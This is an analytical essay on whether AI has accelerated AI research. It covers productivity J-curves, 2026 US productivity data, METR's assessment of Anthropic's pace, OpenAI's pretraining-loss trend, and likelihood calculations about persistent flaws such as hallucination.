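Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by almost 17%. If the reorganisation counts as output, valued at its cost, productivity stays level and then rises by 5%. The statistics first understate growth and then overstate it, but both methods give the same total growth over the three years.

Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes how the theory fits earlier technologies. After the invention of the electric motor and the combustion engine, productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year for 25 years, then growth doubled for ten years from 1915. With computers, productivity again grew slowly for 25 years, then growth accelerated from 1995 to 2005.

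The dip can last much longer if firms keep reorganising. If 15 employees begin a second redesign in the third year, the other 85, each 5% more productive, produce about 89 units, and measured output falls again. Brynjolfsson noticed in 1993 that the cost of each new round of software and training could hide the benefits of the previous one.

The J-curve can be used to excuse almost any disappointing result. If the firm's reorganisation had achieved nothing, measured output would still have been 90 in the second year. Output after a successful reorganisation and a failed one differs only in the third year, so the dip is no evidence that a gain will follow.

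### AI in the productivity statistics of 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, US output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Its annualized growth rate rose from 0.3% in the first quarter (Quartz, 2026) to 2.1% in the second and 4.9% in the third. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated the third-quarter rate at 3.6%, and revised it on December 8. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, warns that quarterly figures are volatile and reports that economists expect large gains from AI in the future.

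The average since the end of 2019 is a better guide. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year over that period, clearly faster than between 2007 and 2019 but barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. Economists disagree about whether AI contributed much to the recent pickup.

Brynjolfsson thinks AI's effects had begun to show up in productivity figures by 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in February his estimate that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and his view that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". The Decoder notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, took the opposite view the same month and adapted Solow's remark to AI.

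The official figure for 2025 was lower than his estimate. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports that the bureau's revised numbers show growth of 2.1%. The ten-year average is 1.4%, so the increase that needs explaining is 0.7 points instead of 1.3.

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies attributes the faster growth to the pandemic. Many firms had kept more workers than they needed because hiring was difficult. As they stopped doing so, output per hour rose without any new technology. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom* (2026), Luck compares industries and finds that this labour hoarding helps explain which ones became more productive, while none of six measures of AI adoption does so to a statistically significant degree.

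Luck also cites a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts total factor productivity for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. This adjusted measure rose by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by 2.5%. This is strong evidence against large gains by that date, but weaker evidence against later gains, because the J-curve also predicts low growth while firms are still investing.

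Economists at the Federal Reserve agree that AI has had little effect so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the recent rise in productivity probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. Luck, however, finds that capital growth slowed, so economists who doubt AI's role have not agreed on another explanation.

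Other estimates fall between the two sides. Jason Furman, a former White House economic adviser, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026 that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (Feng, *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*, 2026). He estimated that output per hour had grown 2.1% a year over that period, or about 14% overall, so AI would account for roughly one thirtieth of the increase. Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, while most have barely started and some are less productive because their staff are still working out what to do with it. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, said he saw no "AI miracle".

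Firms sound more confident. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, even though the effects are unclear in national data. These statements deserve some caution because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had not, and executives also have an incentive to support their share prices. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) argues that the gains will not show until companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building new things with it.

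Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, geekway expects growth to clear that threshold. After almost seven years at 2.3%, growth could fall to about 0.8% for the rest of the decade and Brynjolfsson would still win. But the bet may settle less than it seems to, because he would win whatever caused the growth, even if Luck is right about the pandemic.

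For now, AI's contribution to national productivity is probably positive but small. A large contribution would be hard to reconcile with Luck's comparison of industries or with how many firms barely use AI.

### Which delays apply inside an AI laboratory

National statistics are nearly useless for judging whether AI has sped up AI research, because so few people do that research. Suppose 20,000 of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States are AI researchers, and each produces ten times the average worker's output. If AI doubled their output, national output would rise by about 0.13%. The December revision to a single quarter changed measured output by more than that, about 0.3%. So neither sceptics nor believers can use national figures as evidence about a research speed-up.

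The history is more useful for judging how long to wait. Slow adoption explains much of the delay with electricity, but it hardly applies to AI laboratories. US factories took about twenty years to go from less than 5% electric power to about half. An AI laboratory doesn't have to wait for an old factory to wear out, and it can give its staff a new model within weeks. Claude went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in just over a year.

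The argument that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter also applies poorly to AI research. AI may still be a small part of the whole economy, but it is no longer a small part of how these laboratories work. The argument could still apply to a single flaw, such as hallucination. If only a few of a laboratory's researchers work on it, doubling their productivity might have little visible effect, just as a good return on a small stock of computers did.

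Reorganisation probably delays the benefits of AI even at a laboratory that adopts it immediately. Brynjolfsson warned in 1993 that faster computers could create bottlenecks at each person who handles the information, and Anthropic now expects the people who review Claude's code to become a bottleneck. Staff also take time away from research to build systems that run and monitor agents. New models arrive every few months, so a laboratory may start adapting to the next one before it has finished adapting to the last, like the firm that begins a second redesign in the third year.

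The delay in computers' effect on productivity gives more support to a forecast of faster research than to the claim that research is already much faster. If laboratories are still reorganising to use AI, part of the speed-up has yet to arrive. Someone who thinks research is already much faster has to explain slow fixes by a delay that comes after the research, such as the time it takes to train and release an improved model. That delay is usually months, so it can't explain years without progress on a flaw that researchers were seriously trying to fix.

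The choice of examples also favours the view that AI's effects are merely delayed. People remember electricity and computers because both eventually transformed the economy. They seldom mention technologies that raised similar hopes, also had no visible effect in their early years, and came to nothing. Without knowing how many of those there were, nobody can say how often a technology with no visible early effect succeeds later, so the resemblance to computers does little to show that AI will follow the same path.

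An appeal to delay is therefore informative only if it comes with a deadline. Brynjolfsson's estimate of two to three years between buying computers and their strongest effects on organisations is a reasonable starting point. If we count from the release of Claude Code in February 2025, that period ends between early 2027 and early 2028. If laboratories are still using AI for most of their coding by then but are not fixing flaws any faster, the delay seen with computers will be a weak explanation for the lack of improvement.

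## Measuring the pace of AI progress directly

If AI research has sped up, models should be improving faster across many kinds of task. Evaluators can measure that without waiting until 2028 or relying on any one flaw. The two best records appeared in November 2026. One covers the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, and the other covers how well OpenAI's models predict text. Both show faster progress, but it is much less clear how much of the speedup came from AI.

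### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that these staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

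The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not ask to try those models itself, but it knew when most Anthropic staff had gained access to each one. Those dates measure the pace of research better than release dates do, because a laboratory may use a model long before releasing it.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. The METR team was not unanimous, and it said that 1.3 times or 3 times the old pace would not have been surprising.

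### How many benchmarks become one pace

A single benchmark can rarely track progress for long, because models soon go from failing most of it to passing nearly all of it. METR therefore used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's method gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

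Here α describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α set at 0.1 for two invented benchmarks, the scores would be:

| Model's ability | Easier benchmark (difficulty 140) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 170) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73% | 12% |
| 165 | 92% | 38% |
| 180 | 98% | 73% |

The first improvement shows clearly on the easier benchmark. The second raises the score there by only 6 points, but it shows up on the harder benchmark. In practice, the calculation starts from the known scores, and a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all of them.

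The pace is the number of index points that new models gain per year. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of LessWrong comments that redraw METR's chart, METR's trend line for Anthropic since October 2025 rises by about 29 points a year. METR put the new pace at 1.9 times the old one, so the earlier trend must have been about 15 points a year. New models therefore gain in a little over six months what used to take a year, though this does not make them 1.9 times as good as the old ones.

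METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this figure. The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score and not, as Brinsa explains, the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

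These assumptions matter so much because ability has no natural unit. Suppose a model's score on a hard benchmark rises from 38% to 73%. The model has gained little ability if the newly solved tasks are only slightly harder than those it could already do, but a lot if they are much harder. The same rise in score can therefore raise the index by different amounts.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic. An unusually slow period before October 2025 could also make the later increase look bigger than it is.

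### A jump or a faster trend

A line fitted to only a few models can also make one large jump look like a lasting change of pace. If progress continued at 15 points a year but one unusually large model added an extra 10 points at once, that year's gain would be 25 points. Anyone who took this as the new trend would expect 25 points again the following year, but the gain would be 15.

Claude Mythos Preview may have been such a jump. METR rejects the view that the jump explains all of the faster progress, partly because newer, unreleased models continued the faster trend. dprkay found that a compromise fitted the data quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised the figure to 1.69. dprkay guesses that the pace is now double the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

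That guess is speculative, since the chart has few models and large error bars. dprkay also suggests that the index may tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do. But the guess shows that the data published so far cannot distinguish a doubling that has lasted a year from one that began in the summer. The difference matters for judging unfixed flaws, because three months at double pace add only three extra months of progress.

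AI progress has also accelerated before. Epoch AI earlier compared different curves on four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, which it linked to models that reason step by step. People can therefore speed up progress by finding a better training method, even if AI does none of the research.

### What METR could not publish

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say when a redaction affected them. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

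Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR notes that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Readers can therefore treat the conclusion as the opinion of well-informed outsiders, and can partly check the benchmark trend that supports it. METR also disclosed possible influences on that opinion. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR added that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

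Even if all the evidence were published, the index would cover only well-specified tasks, because a benchmark needs answers that a program or a language model can grade. The choice of a good research question is hard to score, so benchmarks rarely include such work. METR acknowledges that the link between benchmark performance and real-world abilities is uncertain.

Suitable tests are also running out. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a separate evaluation of public models, describes the same combination of fast progress and worse measurement.

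### How much of the acceleration METR credits to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

The interviews support both views. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third, whom dprkay quotes, favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

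In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their work by about 12 times on average, which METR regarded as very loose evidence. These are estimates of their own speed-up, and earlier surveys have shown that people easily overestimate how fast they work. If the estimates were accurate, almost none of the speed-up would have led to faster progress in the models.

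METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". The acceleration METR measured therefore comes mainly from AI helping people, and is little evidence of how fast a laboratory would progress if AI did all the research.

### Tadepalli's reply about research compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but its published findings do not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. If AI lets researchers test twice as many ideas, a sensible laboratory will also give them more chips for those tests, and some of the resulting progress will come from the chips.

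Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's rule to divide the credit between AI labour and research compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and Anthropic also multiplies its research compute by K, research speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, applying this split to METR's 80% gives AI a share of 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%, and research compute 36%. The other 20% remains unexplained.

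These shares can be turned into speeds. If the third of progress that Redwood Research credits to larger training runs continued at its old rate, an overall pace of 1.9 means that the other two thirds ran at (1.9 − ⅓)/⅔, or 2.35 times their old rate:

| Source of the faster research | Share of the acceleration | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI's help to researchers | 44% | 1.46 times (2.35^0.44) |
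| Extra compute for experiments | 36% | 1.36 times (2.35^0.36) |
| Everything else | 20% | 1.19 times (2.35^0.20) |
| All three multiplied | 100% | 2.35 times |

On this reading, the research speed-up would be about 1.5 and the researcher uplift behind it about 2, which matches the most defensible estimate from merged code and surveys. If AI's help to researchers had produced the whole 80% without extra chips, it would have had to make research almost twice as fast. Under Greenblatt's rule, that requires an uplift of about 3.5, well above what those sources support. The match at 2 favours Tadepalli's account, although it depends on several numbers that are guesses.

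Tadepalli's argument assumes that each additional unit of research compute costs the same as the last. That is probably false, because a laboratory may have to take chips away from training or from paying customers. If extra compute gets more expensive, the laboratory buys less of it, and AI's share of the credit is larger. Tadepalli calculates that the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute to bring that share back to 80%.

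*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. These figures do not show how much went to experiments. Steady fourfold annual growth would also have contributed to the earlier pace of progress, so research compute can explain the acceleration only if it began to grow faster.

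METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused the progress that came from those chips. That progress should be included in an estimate of how much slower Anthropic would be without AI, but excluded from an estimate of what AI adds with a fixed supply of chips. The second estimate is the relevant one for a runaway feedback loop that has to continue without more hardware.

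Regular data on how Anthropic uses its chips would help settle this. The company has since proposed publishing such data. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that laboratories should share, along with how much of the research AI does and how well people oversee it.

### Anthropic's August report and its threshold

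Before METR's assessment, the public had mainly Anthropic's own account. In the risk report it published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible.

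METR read both versions. Using figures in the private one, it calculated that a leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

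Reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial. No available measurement was precise enough to support a statement that the factor is below 2. Anthropic's tests of individual tasks could not help much either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, notes that the best of them had saturated.

In May, METR (2026) made a related objection to Anthropic's previous risk report, saying that its argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. By October, METR thought this acceleration was happening.

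On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

This announcement is a forecast by a company with unusually good information. It is evidence that research will speed up soon, and people who cite it as proof that AI has already doubled the pace of research are misreading it. A company preparing to sell shares might gain from sounding close to a breakthrough, but it might also lose from admitting that its products had crossed a safety threshold, so it is unclear whether its motives would lead it to overstate or understate its progress.

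### What OpenAI's pretraining loss measures

OpenAI published a different kind of measure on November 22. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen.

The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 25% probability would have a loss of 1.39. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69. Perplexity converts the loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would produce it, which is four in the first case and two in the second.

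OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so laboratories should track how fast that intelligence improves. Pachocki published results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI tested on the same text from its own code. Unlike a benchmark made of questions, this kind of test never reaches a point where most models get everything right.

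METR fitted two straight lines to the results and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. Other ways of fitting the trend put the increase in pace between fourfold and tenfold, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

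The ratio is so large partly because the earlier trend was nearly flat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. At the rates METR found, the loss fell by about 0.07 in the more than three years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. The recent rate is about seven times the earlier rate but only a little over three times the average for the whole period, which is still a large increase.

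### Other reasons for the fall in loss

Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction GPT-4o would look worse than it was, making the early trend too flat and the ratio too high. The change in tokenization could not have caused a break in 2026. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the curve's shape comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

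*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, proposes an explanation for the break in the loss that doesn't require AI to have sped up research. It says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When the company solved the problem, it could use two years of accumulated human research and a stock of chips that earlier models had not fully used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The break in the loss falls close to that date.

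gw does not claim that this is certainly true, only that METR should have treated it as the explanation to beat. That seems fair. If gw is right, the rapid fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. If AI is driving it, the loss should continue to fall quickly through 2027, or even faster.

Data from a second laboratory help somewhat in choosing between them. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, in reply to OpenAI's. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's stayed nearly level. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI's sevenfold figure combines an acceleration shared by both companies with a recovery specific to OpenAI. But the two companies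 used different texts, so their curves cannot be compared directly.

Capability can also change without a matching change in loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so does not affect the loss.

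The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss showed a break that appears in neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index. In a December 5 note, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Progress in that skill could have kept benchmark scores rising while pretraining stood still, so the later improvement in pretraining would not stand out in them. Techkoll stresses that this is a hypothesis and that METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

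The loss data show that pretraining at OpenAI is improving much faster than it was in 2025. They are weaker evidence that AI caused the change, and they do not support a claim that AI progress as a whole is seven times faster.

### How direct measures affect the argument from flaws

People who argue from unfixed flaws infer the speed of research from its final effect on one problem. Benchmark trends measure an earlier step, the general improvement of models. Once that step is measured reasonably well, the persistence of hallucination is mostly evidence about the last step, from better models to a repaired flaw. A sceptic who accepts that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled but still sees many invented answers should conclude that hallucination is hard to fix or has low priority, rather than that the pace has not changed.

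The flaw is still relevant because the direct measurement is imprecise. Someone who gives no weight to METR's hidden evidence must consider estimates as low as 1.1, and slow repair across many flaws would be a reason to prefer the lower ones. The pace of repair is less useful to someone who trusts METR's judgement. Neither the index nor the pace of repair is enough to determine how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

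The index is especially insensitive to flaws that do not improve, so believers are wrong to treat a rising index as proof that models are becoming better in every way. If scores on a hallucination test stay level while scores on other tests rise, the calculation gives that test a small α, because its results are hardly related to ability. The test then has little influence on the index, and the flaw could persist indefinitely without slowing the measured pace. The Princeton study of agents similarly found that accuracy rose while reliability on web tasks hardly changed.

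Pretraining loss is even less informative about truthfulness. OpenAI measured it on code, not on factual questions. A model with a low loss may still guess when it should abstain, since developers usually teach abstention after pretraining. Better prediction probably helps a model know more facts, so it could reduce wrong answers the way Claude Fable 5.2 did, without making the model more willing to admit ignorance.

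Even if a flaw responds to general progress, the effect of AI's help may be too small to notice within a year. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers on a fixed test, and this number fell by 20% a year at the old pace. After a year, 80 would remain at the old pace and about 65 at 1.9 times that pace. If the only change were that AI's help made research 1.46 times as fast, the overall pace would be about 1.3 times the old one, and about 75 would remain. A change of grader or one unusually good release could easily produce a difference between 80 and 75.

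Anthropic could improve on this with data it probably already has. It could run one unchanged hallucination test on every model in METR's series, including the unreleased ones, and plot wrong answers and abstentions against the same dates. If wrong answers have fallen about twice as fast since October 2025, without more abstentions, the faster progress extends to truthfulness. If their rate of decline has not changed, the doubling is limited to the kinds of task in the index.

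## Calculating how far an unfixed flaw should change a forecast

Outsiders don't have Anthropic's unpublished test results, and often all they know about a flaw is that it remains. A short calculation shows how much this should change a forecast. It starts by giving a 50% chance to METR's estimate for Anthropic, that AI models have improved at 1.9 times their old pace since October 2025, and a 50% chance to the pace not having changed. Most of the other inputs are guesses, so the results are illustrations rather than estimates.

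### A constant chance of a fix

Suppose developers fix a flaw at a constant rate, λ, per year of ordinary research. The chance that the flaw survives t years of research is then e^(−λt). If λ is 0.2, a fix takes five years on average, and the chance of a fix in any one year is about 18%.

If research runs a times as fast for T years, developers do aT years of ordinary work in that time, and the flaw survives with probability e^(−λaT). At the old pace it would have survived with probability e^(−λT). Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for acceleration:

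likelihood ratio = e^(−λ(a−1)T)

The ratio depends on λ and on the amount of extra research, (a−1)T. October 2025 to December 2026 is 14 months, or 1.17 years, so a pace of 1.9 adds 0.9 × 1.17 = 1.05 years of research. With λ at 0.2, the flaw had a 64% chance of remaining unfixed over those months with acceleration and 79% without it. The ratio of these is 0.81, which lowers belief in the acceleration from 50% to 45%.

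| Assumptions | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2, pace 1.9, 14 months | 0.81 | 45% |
| Same, but λ = 1 | 0.35 | 26% |
| Same as first row, but only 30% of the extra speed reaches this flaw | 0.94 | 48% |
| Same as first row, but the faster pace began three months ago | 0.96 | 49% |
| Same as first row, but a pace of 1.7, counting only the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI | 0.85 | 46% |
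| Same as first row, but a claimed pace of 10 | 0.12 | 11% |

A persistent flaw such as hallucination is therefore strong enough evidence to reasonably dismiss a claimed tenfold speed-up, but only weak evidence against a doubling.

The first row also assumes that users see a fix as soon as researchers find it. If a fix takes six months to reach a released model, only 8 of the 14 months count, and belief falls to 47%.

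The 30% in the third row is invented, but there is evidence that general progress only partly reduces hallucination. When Jackson and colleagues compared their hallucination benchmark with an index of overall ability, they found that more capable models did not reliably hallucinate less. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did better on their test than several newer models that beat it on general tasks.

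The second row, with λ at 1, is the hardest to defend. It assumes that ordinary research takes a year on average to fix the flaw. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so hallucination had lasted 2.9 years in public by October 2025. The chance of it lasting that long was 6% if λ is 1, compared with 56% if λ is 0.2. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely in 2022 should have given the faster one a probability of about 9% by October 2025. Hallucination is embarrassing because it has gone unfixed for years, but those years also suggest that it is hard to fix, which makes it weaker evidence about research speed.

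### Uncertainty about how hard the flaw is

Instead of choosing one value of λ, a forecaster can start with many and use the flaw's history to weigh them. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives the mathematics and explains why things that have lasted a long time often go on to last longer. For example, a book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three.

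With a single known λ, age makes no difference. A flaw that has survived ten years has the same chance of surviving the next one as a new flaw. If λ is unknown, though, every year without a fix makes the high values less likely. Suppose all values of λ seemed equally likely at first. After t₀ years without a fix, each value has a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀), and averaging the chance of surviving another t years over these weights gives

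chance of lasting t more research-years = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A flaw that has lasted 2.9 years has a one-half chance of lasting another 2.9. Its survival suggests that it was probably hard to fix all along. As Ord stresses, it has not become any harder in the meantime. Similarly, the flaws that remain on a list are harder on average because developers fix the easy ones first.

At the old pace, hallucination had a 2.9/(2.9 + 1.17), or 71%, chance of lasting until December 2026. At 1.9 times that pace, the same period contained the equivalent of 2.22 years of research, which lowered the chance to 57%. The likelihood ratio is 0.79, so belief in the faster pace falls to 44%, almost the same as in the first model.

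The two models' results differ more for extreme claims. Belief in a tenfold pace now falls to 22% instead of 11%, because some flaws may be so hard that even ten times the research would probably not fix them. Uncertainty also weakens the evidence in the milder case. After 2.9 years, the average value of λ is 1/2.9, or 0.34. Treating that average as certain would give a ratio of 0.70 and a belief of 41%.

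In this model, the oldest complaints are the weakest evidence. Marcus has written since 1998 that neural networks struggle outside the range of their training data. If we count that as 28 years without a fix, the ratio is 0.97. But far fewer people worked on neural networks in 1998. If the amount of research grew by 25% a year, the work done in those 28 years equals about four and a half years of work at the 2025 rate, and the ratio drops to 0.84.

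The formula also assumes that λ could be very close to zero. Ord shows that if λ must be above some minimum, very long survival eventually stops being a reason to expect further survival. A value near zero is at least conceivable for hallucination, since some researchers think nobody will ever eliminate it.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson did a similar calculation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person. One of Davidson's starting points was a 1 in 300 chance that researchers would build AGI in the first year of trying. After 64 years of failure, from 1956 to 2020, the yearly chance falls only to 1 in 364. Someone who started with such a low expectation should not be very surprised by six decades of failure.

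The same failure lowers a forecast much more if the forecast started out optimistic. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year and falls to 1 in 66 after 64 years of failure. Davidson rejects this starting point because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Likewise, people who expected a quick fix for hallucination in 2022 have more reason to change their minds than people who expected a long wait, though they may mostly have learned that the problem is hard.

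### How long open problems have lasted

The best data on how long research problems last come from mathematics. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) used a Wikipedia list to date 144 conjectures and the solutions to the 60 that mathematicians had settled by January 2012. A constant 1% chance of being settled each year, which implies an average wait of 100 years, fitted the data reasonably well, but so did several other curves. The data are too limited to show whether old conjectures are harder to settle than new ones.

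Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that half of such conjectures were still open after 117 years, or a resolution rate of about 0.6% a year. This is not really independent evidence, because Bergal's list also came from Wikipedia. Both lists probably miss many conjectures that were settled within a few years and then forgotten.

If hallucination were as hard to solve as a famous conjecture, at a rate of 1% a year, the likelihood ratio for a pace of 1.9 over 14 months would be 0.99. The persistence of hallucination would then be practically no evidence about research speed. Most software flaws are surely easier to fix than that, and there seems to be no similar record of how long AI flaws last. A value of 0.2 for λ is therefore a guess that places hallucination between a famous conjecture and an ordinary bug in difficulty.

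Such a rate is easy to misuse. Hisano and Sornette put the chance that someone would solve the P versus NP problem by 2024 at 41%. (The problem asks whether every question whose answers are easy to check is also easy to answer.) That figure seems to be the chance of a solution within 53 years of 1971, when the problem was first stated. But by 2012 they knew it had gone unsolved for 41 of those years. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was about 11%.

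When a flaw's age is the only thing known about it, the range of plausible outcomes is very wide. Ord describes a rule by the astrophysicist Richard Gott, which gives a 95% chance that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its current age. Gott tested it on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day the rule was published, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within the predicted range. For hallucination in October 2025, the rule predicts an end between four weeks and 113 years later.

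Past waiting times also stop being a good guide when the way people do research changes. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that had been open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. At 1% a year, the chance of the conjecture being settled in 2026 was 1%. One such surprise proves little, but AI has settled many open problems in mathematics this year. The speed-up in mathematics must be far greater than 1.9, so we shouldn't assume that research on every kind of problem has accelerated by the same factor.

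### What a measured error rate adds

Both models treat a flaw as either fixed or not fixed, which throws away most of the evidence. Suppose a model gets 20% of the questions on a fixed test wrong in October 2025, and that errors halve every 18 months at the old pace. After 14 months:

| Pace | Error rate in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Old pace | 11.7% |
| 1.9 times the old pace, with 30% of the extra speed reaching this flaw | 10.1% |
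| 1.9 times the old pace, with all of it reaching this flaw | 7.2% |

In all three cases the model still hallucinates, so someone who asks only whether the flaw remains can't tell them apart. A good test can distinguish at least the first from the last.

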